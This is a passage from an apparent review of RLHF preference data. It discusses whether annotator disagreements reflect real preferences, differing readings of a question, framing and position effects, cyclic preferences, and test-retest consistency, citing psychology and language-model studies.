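More specific questions would help to show whether annotators have different preferences or just interpret the question differently. Suppose someone has lost a job and asks a chatbot for advice. One reply lists benefits to claim, and the other mostly offers sympathy. Annotators split 60–40 over which is more helpful. Researchers could ask the same people which reply is more informative, which is more comforting, and which they would rather receive. If nearly everyone agrees on all three, the original split came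 from different interpretations of "helpful". If they agree about information and comfort but still split over which reply they would rather receive, they have different preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests of differential item functioning, a method from psychology, for larger data sets. Researchers match people from different groups who give similar answers to other questions about the same quality, then check whether their answers to one question still differ by group. If so, the groups may be reading that question differently. Researchers can also ask annotators what they thought a criterion meant.

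People with different preferences may need different replies, but if they disagree because they read the question differently, the question needs to be clearer. Training a reward model for each person can't correct a misreading. If an annotator would want sympathy after losing a job but takes "helpful" to mean "informative", the model will learn to give that person a list of unemployment benefits.

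## The view that judgements are formed while people answer

On this view, people often have no settled opinion until someone asks. They form one while answering, so the question's wording, its format and the other items on the screen help to determine the answer. This differs from the case of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", who still has a settled opinion about which of two replies is more informative.

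In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic (1995) thinks that people often form their preferences as they answer, at least when the options are important, complex and unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. He introduces the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The people Slovic describes resemble the third umpire, while Thurstone's judge resembles the first, who reports what he sees and is sometimes wrong.

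A hidden score requires that people's preferences don't depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or how people are asked to respond (procedure invariance). Psychologists have found violations of both.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired gambles that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

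If a single hidden value determined both answers, students should have put the higher price on the bet they chose. But when they had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time.

Random mistakes don't explain this imbalance well. If people had one preference and made mistakes equally often in both tasks, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. To explain these figures with a single preference plus noise, we would have to assume that the choices were almost random. Yet most students never described a preference as "slight", and they rated the preferences they later reversed just as strong as the ones they kept.

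Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds count for more. In a later experiment that Slovic describes, researchers replaced some cash prizes with things such as cinema passes and dinners, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This fits the explanation, because a dinner doesn't give people a sum of money to start from.

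A general preference model wouldn't resolve most of these conflicts, even though it can represent cycles. Slovic cites a 1990 experiment that tested whether reversals came from cyclic choices by having people also compare each bet with a fixed sum of cash. Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. The rest arose because people ordered the same options differently when choosing than when pricing.

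Reversals are also hard to remove. When 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions, they still gave the long shot a higher price in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer bet. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by controlling for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals remained. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions under which annotators rarely work.

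An AI developer could cause a similar reversal by asking for choices in one project and ratings in another. Slovic describes a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. When people choose, they seem to favour the option that is better on the quality they consider most important, because that choice is easy to justify. When they fill in a number, they have to weigh one quality against the other. An annotator might likewise choose the more accurate of two replies but give the more readable one a higher mark when rating each alone.

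### How the wording changes the answer

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked groups of students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Each group chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble.

| Wording | Certain result | Gamble | Chose certain result | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
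| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

Both rows describe the same programmes. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses and feel each additional life saved or lost less strongly. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so the certain gain looks attractive. Six hundred deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people would rather gamble than accept a certain loss.

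More than 70% of one group chose the certain result, while more than 70% of the other group, which saw different wording, rejected it. A learner trained on the pooled answers, 47% of which were for the certain result, would wrongly infer that people were nearly indifferent.

When annotators compare AI outputs, both the instructions and the replies can frame the question. One reply might tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, while the other says that 10% die. If annotators prefer the first, the reward model will learn to favour that wording. This may be reasonable, since a reassuring tone can be a merit in a reply to a patient. A preference that changes with the wording of the annotators' instructions is harder to defend, because the replies are the same.

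### What a third option does

In a model with hidden scores and errors that don't depend on the list of options, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. This condition, called regularity, holds because anyone who would pick *A* from a list of *A*, *B* and *C* would also pick *A* from *A* and *B*. The blue bus example violates Luce's rule but not regularity, because the blue bus took passengers from the red bus without adding any to the car.

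Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported violations of regularity, in which adding an option makes an existing one more popular. In the attraction effect, the new option is clearly worse than *A* but not clearly worse than *B*, and *A* becomes more popular. For example, annotators might be evenly split between a thorough reply and a brief one until they also see a third reply that is as long as the thorough one but contains a mistake. The thorough reply is now obviously better than the third, which gives annotators a reason to choose it. If its share rose from 50% to 58%, no fixed set of scores could explain the increase, even with correlated errors.

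The compromise effect also involves a third option. *Context Effects without Context Attribute Balance as a Reason for Choice* (2005) describes it as the tendency of an option to gain a larger share of choices when a new option makes it the middle one. People who aren't sure which quality matters more may find the middle option easiest to justify. They could therefore choose a medium-length reply more often when a very long one is added, even if nobody wants the very long one.

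These effects may be weak for chatbot replies. The attraction effect appears mainly when numbers describe the options, as when a toaster oven is given a durability of 7.2. It typically disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room, and reading a reply is arguably more like tasting than like comparing specifications. A pairwise comparison also has no third option to influence the choice. The risk is greater when annotators rank several replies, as InstructGPT's contractors did, because splitting the ranking into pairs loses the record of which other replies were on the list.

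### Left or right

Position can affect a choice even when the items are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences between the stockings that didn't exist. In Wu's own experiment on choice blindness, annotators usually failed to notice that someone had swapped their choice, which is another reason not to rely on people's explanations.

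Annotators normally see two replies side by side or one after the other, so a habit of favouring one position could decide close comparisons. Developers can randomise the order so that the habit doesn't favour any particular reply, but it still weakens the signal. Suppose that *A*'s hidden score is one point higher than *B*'s and that being on the right adds another point to a reply's score. *A* wins 88% of the time when it is on the right and 50% when it is on the left, for an average of 69%. A Bradley-Terry model that ignores position would estimate the gap between the replies as 0.8 instead of 1.

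### Answers without an opinion

People sometimes answer questions without having an opinion. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's survey answers on several political issues correlated only weakly over time. Some respondents gave essentially random answers when asked the same question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

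Two chatbot greetings that differ by one word could produce non-attitudes, because most people have no reason to prefer either. So could two explanations of a tax rule that the annotator doesn't understand. If the form has no "tie" option, these answers are recorded as preferences. Non-attitudes probably also make the other effects stronger, since someone with no opinion is more easily swayed by the position of a reply or the wording of a question.

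### Checking answers before combining them

In their 2026 paper, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF depends on three assumptions: people have preferences about the outputs, the task captures those preferences, and combining the answers recovers the right signal. Research on how people differ has mostly challenged the last assumption. They think developers should check the other two first, because no method of combining answers can recover preferences that the answers never contained.

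In their simple model, an annotator's underlying preference between two replies is *A*, *B* or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The observed answer also depends on the conditions, such as the time, the wording and the order of the replies. Most data sets record each annotator's answer under only one set of conditions, so an answer of "*A*" could come from any of the three states. If the annotator has a genuine preference, changing irrelevant conditions should almost never change the answer. Developers therefore need to ask some questions again under different conditions.

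Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories and propose a different treatment for each.

| Category | Where the answer comes from | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Extreme changes on content that gives no reason to prefer anything | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement from whatever stands out at the time | Different answers to equivalent wordings, where several criteria are reasonable | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
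| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task, misuses the scale or doesn't read carefully | Illogical answers, such as a high mark for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | Similar answers across occasions and wordings | Use it for training, and represent differences between people |

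Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences partly by whether the content offers a plausible basis for an opinion, which leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. A greeting that seems empty to a researcher might strike an annotator as friendly one day and insincere the next.

### Can a noise model handle this?

Defenders of hidden scores can reasonably reply that someone who picks *A* over *B* in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for *A*, and that it doesn't matter whether this preference existed before the question. The Bradley-Terry model represents it as a score gap of 1.1, and training on it will make the chatbot favour *A* slightly.

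Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from legitimate considerations, as with an annotator who usually cares more about accuracy than warmth but sometimes doesn't. They object that a figure of 75% can also have causes a chatbot shouldn't learn from. An annotator might always choose the reply on the right, where *A* happened to appear three times out of four. Another might have no opinion and answer at random, which produces exactly three choices of *A* in four trials a quarter of the time. A model given only the answers would treat all three annotators alike.

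A better noise model can correct some of this. If developers record which reply was on the right, they can estimate the effect of position and subtract it. Collecting more answers makes random choices less likely to look like a preference. Random answers also do limited damage to a pooled reward model, because they shrink the gaps between scores without favouring any reply.

Random answers cause more trouble for personal reward models, and repeating a question a few times may not reveal them. In one hypothetical group, 30% of annotators always give the same answer and 70% toss a coin. In another, everyone has a weak preference and follows it 77% of the time. In both groups, half of the people with a preference favour *A* and half favour *B*. Two answers from the same person match 65% of the time in either group, and three answers all match 47.5% of the time. The match rates differ only from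 the fourth answer on, when all four answers match for 39% of people in the first group and 36% in the second. A developer who trained personal models on two or three answers to each question could wrongly attribute a preference to most of the first group.

Wording is the hardest case for the noise model, because there may be no neutral version of the question. In the disease problem, 67% of all answers would favour the certain result if nine tenths of people saw the wording about lives saved, but only 27% would if nine tenths saw the wording about deaths. Collecting more answers makes either estimate more precise, but the estimate still depends on the designer's mix of wordings. Similarly, the person who picks *A* in 75% of contexts might pick *A* at a different rate in a different selection of contexts.

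So the reply works when the variation is random, or when developers can measure its cause and agree on what to subtract. Otherwise, Ghafouri and colleagues are right that using a single noise term means deciding which influences should count without saying so. They have not shown that acting on their categories produces better chatbots, and they leave open how filtering or reweighting answers would affect reward models. They also acknowledge that full checks would be expensive and suggest starting by repeating a small share of the questions.

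### Why the view doesn't make feedback worthless

Neither Slovic nor Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that RLHF need not be abandoned, and they expect preferences to be stable in many comparisons where one reply is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether a reply about a political controversy is balanced or evasive.

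Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments supports this distinction. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the certain gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, although it is better by $10 whatever happens. Presenting the choice as two decisions had hidden this advantage. When the researchers added up the outcomes and showed the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better combination.

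Slovic therefore recommends helping people to form their preferences carefully. He discusses surveys that ask what people would pay for environmental improvements. In one experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic and two colleagues had proposed breaking the survey questions into separate dimensions and helping people to weigh them. They compared the survey's designers to architects building a defensible value rather than archaeologists uncovering one.

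For chatbot replies, annotators could judge accuracy, clarity and tone separately before deciding which reply is better overall. But whoever chooses those criteria may influence the result. Slovic cites a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who help patients choose a treatment. If the discussion helps create the patient's preference, the doctor has to guide it consciously without taking over the decision.

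## Are cyclic preferences real or noise?

A reward model gives each reply one score, so it can't represent a cycle. This matters little if cycles are only noise, because the scores average out people's mistakes. But if cycles are stable, so that the same people would give the same answers again next week, the scores don't match what they chose. Huang and colleagues, who designed a model that can represent cycles, cite a 1969 experiment as evidence that human preferences often form them, but psychologists have argued about that experiment for decades.

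### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tested whether he could reliably produce cycles, since earlier studies had found no significant ones. He didn't claim that cycles were common. He used five gambles, each paying a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *B* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
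| *C* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *D* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *E* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize, so they would choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, *C* over *D* and *D* over *E*. Between *A* and *E*, the small differences add up to one too large to ignore, so they would choose *E* for its better odds. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

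Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who mostly took the bigger prize in neighbouring pairs but preferred *E* to *A*. Over five weekly sessions, they judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

Six of the eight students made majority choices that formed cycles, all in the predicted direction. One student chose *A* over *B* 75% of the time, *B* over *C* 85%, *C* over *D* 80% and *D* over *E* 85%, but also chose *E* over *A* 85% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly in an interview. When asked whether it could lead to inconsistent preferences, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

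Annotators could follow a similar rule. They might ignore one extra minor error in a reply that reads better, but not four. Tversky proved that cycles can arise even when people ignore nothing. If people compare two options on each of three or more features and add up the advantages, they can be sure of avoiding cycles only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size.

But the cycles depended on careful spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave the preliminary test to 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he shrank the steps in the prize. Chatbot replies rarely differ in such carefully spaced steps.

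### The sum-to-2 test

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person's pooled choices can form a cycle even if she never has a cyclic preference. In their example, a student regularly asks his adviser to choose between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre at the same rate. She chooses whichever place is closer to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in three different buildings. Her ranking is consistent on each day but changes from day to day, so pooling her answers creates a cycle in the same way that pooling votes from three groups of people can.

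Their test asks whether any mixture of rankings could explain a person's choices. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "*A* over *B*", "*B* over *C*" and "*C* over *A*". If a person answers from one ranking at one moment and another ranking the next, the three probabilities add up to the average number of statements that her rankings satisfy. Therefore

P(*A* beats *B*) + P(*B* beats *C*) + P(*C* beats *A*) ≤ 2.

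The adviser's choices add up to exactly 2. A cycle of 60% choices passes the test, at 1.8, and a cycle of 70% choices fails, at 2.1. Choices can also fail without forming a cycle. Suppose a second adviser chooses *A* over *B* 90% of the time, *B* over *C* 90% and *A* over *C* 70%. These choices rank *A* first, *B* second and *C* third, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. With up to five options, if every set of three passes the test in both directions, some mixture of rankings fits all the win rates.

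The student in Tversky's experiment who chose *E* over *A* 85% of the time also chose *A* over *C* 70% of the time and *C* over *E* 60%. These proportions add up to 2.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 2, but with 20 answers per pair that excess is less than one standard error. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together for each student. Six of the eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so significantly (*p* = 0.01), and another was borderline (*p* = 0.05).

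Tversky's own statistics were also flawed. He had rejected weak stochastic transitivity, under which majority choices cannot form a cycle, for five students. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong distribution, and that only one violation was significant under the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

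They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who judged Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only two of the 54 sets of answers failed the test significantly, and a 5% test could produce that many failures by chance. However, both came from the same student, each with a *p*-value below 0.01. That is harder to explain by chance, so the student may really have had cyclic preferences.

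The experiment also shows why a count of cycles is a poor measure. One student's answers contained 55 cycles in 200 sets of three and still passed easily. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce about 50, so a high count can mean that a person has no strong preferences.

These results call for caution because the test can easily miss moderate cycles. With three options and 20 answers per pair, it would detect a 70% cycle only about one time in seven. Each pair would need about 250 answers for the expected excess from such a cycle to reach two standard errors. More data would not help the test detect a 60% cycle, because a mixture of rankings could produce the same win rates.

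Passing the test also doesn't justify giving each option a single score. The adviser passes, but Bradley-Terry scores would predict 50% for each of her choices, as they do for any evenly balanced cycle. A learner given her teaching location could predict every choice by using a separate set of scores for each building. So if cycles come from changing rankings, the learner should look for what changes the rankings.

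### Replies and later experiments

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects that win rates alone can't settle the question. Suppose a person answers all three questions once in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and in the other 34 she gives the reverse cycle. The three probabilities add up to 1.98, so she passes the test even though every round contains a cycle. Nobody can check whether Tversky's students answered like this, because the surviving records don't show which answers occurred together.

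Birnbaum would instead ask each question twice in every round. He assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a round but that she slips with probability *e*. Her two answers to a question then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so if they differ 18% of the time, she slips 10% of the time. Researchers can then calculate how many cycles slips alone would produce. Unlike the sum-to-2 analysis, this method doesn't assume that each answer is independent of the others. Birnbaum argues that the available data fit a model in which slips are independent better than one in which answers are.

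Later experiments have had mixed results. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several attempts to repeat Tversky's study failed to reproduce his pattern, and few individuals followed his rule. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way Tversky's theory predicts. These violations are less convincing as evidence of cyclic preferences because changing rankings could also cause them.

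The strongest claim for real cycles comes from *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), which used response times as well as choices. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so speed can help distinguish a real preference from a slip. In two data sets, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that a substantial share of the transitivity violations reflected genuinely cyclic preferences, which no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain. This is good evidence that such preferences exist, provided speed is a reliable sign of how strong a preference is. It doesn't show how often they occur when people compare chatbot replies.

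### Why chatbot data can't answer the question

Most preference data sets for language models contain only one judgement per pair, so an analyst who finds a cycle can't tell whether it is stable or comes from a mistake, a change of mind or pooling different people's answers.

Many data sets can't contain a cycle. A cycle needs at least three replies, so a prompt with only two can't produce one. InstructGPT's contractors ranked replies, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the person would have given cyclic answers had they compared the replies two at a time. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't contain one either.

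*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appears in 14 pairs. Having five people judge each pair shows how much people disagree about it, but not whether any one of them would give the same cycle again.

### Cycles in the choices of language models

Researchers can easily ask a language model the same question many times. In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues reported doing this with seven models with public weights, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B. The models compared 50 items in every possible pair on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings.

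The researchers measured how far the models' choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that must hold if choices come from a single hidden score for each item plus independent noise. To allow for chance violations, they simulated choices from a single ordering in which the win rate could rise in any way with the gap between two items. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. They remained significant when each wording and order was analysed separately, so position and phrasing don't explain them. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

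Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several consistent orderings, rather than concluding that its preferences are cyclic. They fitted up to five orderings per model. The mixture usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its orderings but 41st in the main one, so some of the inconsistency reflects confusion about facts.

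A mixture of orderings doesn't explain every violation of strong transitivity. Gemma 3 12B violated it on all four tasks but needed only one ordering on three of them. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings. Their simulations estimate the gap between two items from average win rates, which only approximates the gap in hidden scores. The claim that no single ordering could explain the choices is therefore a little stronger than the test supports.

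These results are about language models, so they don't show that human annotators have cyclic preferences or that an annotator mixes several rankings. They matter for training when a language model supplies the feedback, because a single score would misrepresent that model's choices.

### The data that would settle it

To find out whether people's cyclic preferences are real or noise, researchers would need the same annotators to compare the same AI outputs repeatedly. For example, each annotator would judge every pair among three replies to one prompt twice per round, as Birnbaum suggests, and complete ten rounds on different days, giving 60 answers. The researchers would then count the rounds in which an annotator gave the same cycle both times. If annotators make mistakes in 10% of their answers, the expected results are as follows.

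| What the annotator has | Rounds with the same cycle twice |
|---|---|
| One ranking, or a ranking that changes only between rounds | 0.7% |
| A ranking that changes with every answer, drawn equally from the adviser's three | 7% |
| A stable cycle | 53% |

An annotator with a stable cycle would repeat it in about five of the ten rounds, while one with a fixed ranking would almost never do so. Replies are probably easier to remember than gambles, and an annotator who remembered a slip might repeat it, so the researchers would need to put many other questions between repeats. They should also randomise which reply appears on the left, record response times, and offer a "tie" button.

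The choice of replies and annotators matters as much as the number of answers. Cycles would be most likely to appear with replies written to differ in small steps, like Tversky's gambles. To find out how common cycles are in practice, the researchers would also need replies drawn at random from a chatbot's ordinary output and annotators not selected for inconsistency.

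## Do people give the same answer twice?

Collecting more answers averages out random errors, but not errors that lean in one direction, such as those caused by tiredness or the wording of the question. Suppose people are evenly split between two replies, but tiredness adds three percentage points to the share who choose the shorter one. This shift would be hard to detect with a hundred answers, because the standard error is five points. With ten thousand, the standard error is half a point, so a 53% win rate would look like solid evidence that people prefer the shorter reply.

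Researchers need to ask the same people the same question again to tell random error from a systematic shift, but they rarely do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a recent count from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Of more than 80,000 papers, 56 reported test-retest consistency.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people gave consistent ratings in PRISM, where they rate chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The researchers used text embeddings, which turn each prompt into a vector, to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

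| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The median PRISM annotator's inconsistency rate, 56.4%, is surprisingly high, at nearly three times the overall rate. It probably comes from a much larger pool described in the appendix, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. A few people with many consistent pairs could also explain the gap, but earlier drafts of the paper reported that only 27% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. PRISM asks people to rate several chatbots' replies to one message, so many pairs in the larger pool probably involve different replies, and it isn't inconsistent to give a good reply 80 and a bad one 40.

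Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In 44 of them, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. The two ratings in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. One annotator gave both 89 and 15 to an accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt).

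Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no opinion, 14 to a judgement formed on the spot, four to carelessness or confusion, and one to a real but unsettled preference. These are their interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators. They also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large changes happen but not how often. Some of the identical replies may also have appeared in different conversations, and the same reply could have suited one conversation better than another.

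Someone's ratings can also change without their preferences changing. A person in a bad mood might rate every reply 20 points lower and still rank them in the same order.

### When a change of wording moves the average

No annotator saw the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so the 240 differences come from seven pairs of similar requests. In four of these pairs, the researchers expected people to rate one request as more harmful. For example, one request is about how a school records and shares grades, and the other is about what personal details it keeps about its students. About 106 of the 240 differences went in the expected direction, so those are hardly evidence of inconsistency.

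The researchers considered the requests in the other three pairs equivalent. On these pairs, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the request | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

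Large changes were about as common for the app as for the reactor. For the app, they went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a learner could safely average them. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points.

The reactor result is the study's best evidence of a systematic shift, but it relies on one researcher's judgement that the two requests are equivalent. The first request mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power output, so an annotator could reasonably find the first more worrying.

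### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards. When they split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency, the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They then simulated majority votes by panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on harm for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so for 11.

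The paper's figure of 18.6% for verdicts flipped by filtering seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts is 18.7%. Removing only the less consistent half would flip about 11%. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that.

To measure consistency without using repeated answers, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings, so a low ratio counts as consistent.

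A ceiling effect could explain why the consistent annotators seemed stricter, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 can't vary much. Dividing by the person's own variation partly corrects for this. If the few low ratings are scattered at random, the ratio will be about 1, which doesn't count as consistent.

But the ceiling can still matter within a theme. Suppose two people each rate five harmful requests on one theme and five harmless requests on other themes, and both give all the harmless ones 0. The first person gives every harmful request 100, while the second gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, depending on how bad they are. For the harmful theme, the ratio is 0 for the first person and 0.69 for the second, while their average ratings across all ten requests are 50 and 30. The first person therefore looks stricter and more consistent, although both might repeat every rating exactly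 a week later. The link between strictness and consistency could come partly from people like the second, who distinguish degrees of harm.

### The same comparison, days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of preferences between chatbot replies. Participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

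If every pair were equally difficult, a 68% match would mean that people give their usual answer 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This ignores answers of "about the same", which counted as a change. The researchers picked pairs that differed substantially in content, so people weren't changing their answers just because the options were nearly identical. With so little data, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

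Larger studies have used moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The same six comparisons appeared in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated comparisons.

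In the second of two experiments, 82 people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided people. Wrong clicks don't explain the difference, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 68% for chatbot replies, because here each answer was compared with the person's most common answer instead of with one earlier answer. After allowing for variation between people, two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time on the divisive pairs. On the closest pair, which split people 53 to 47, two different people would disagree about half the time. By the measure Saravanan and colleagues propose, most of the conflict over that pair therefore reflects lasting differences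 between people.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of repeats, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less so when the details were evenly divided. The average annotator may be less consistent than this, because the study began with 1,410 people and the analysis included only those who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

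This fits the hidden-score view, in which people contradict themselves mainly when two items are close in value. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models were less similar the further apart the sessions were. Independent random errors would reduce the similarity by the same amount whatever the interval, so some people's way of deciding seems to have changed. Some of them came to consider fewer details, while others changed without a clear pattern, perhaps because of mood or attention.

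A learner that averages all of a person's answers would mix their old rule with their new one. Keswani and colleagues think the learner should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they acknowledge that it can't tell from choices alone why someone changed.

Repeated ratings can also change because of how researchers select the items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new ratings correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's new ratings correlated with their own first ratings. The researchers had included texts on which the first ratings were far apart. Such texts are more likely to have received an unusual first rating, and unusual ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so the selection may explain some of what looks like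 a move towards a shared standard.

Some similarity judgements seem fairly stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how alike two chatbot replies were on a five-point scale, then rate the same pair again in reverse order after a substantial delay. The average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points, depending on the kind of similarity, which is equivalent to a fifth to a third of the ratings moving by one point. Because these were ratings, they don't measure how often people would change an odd-one-out choice.

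### Fatigue and stress

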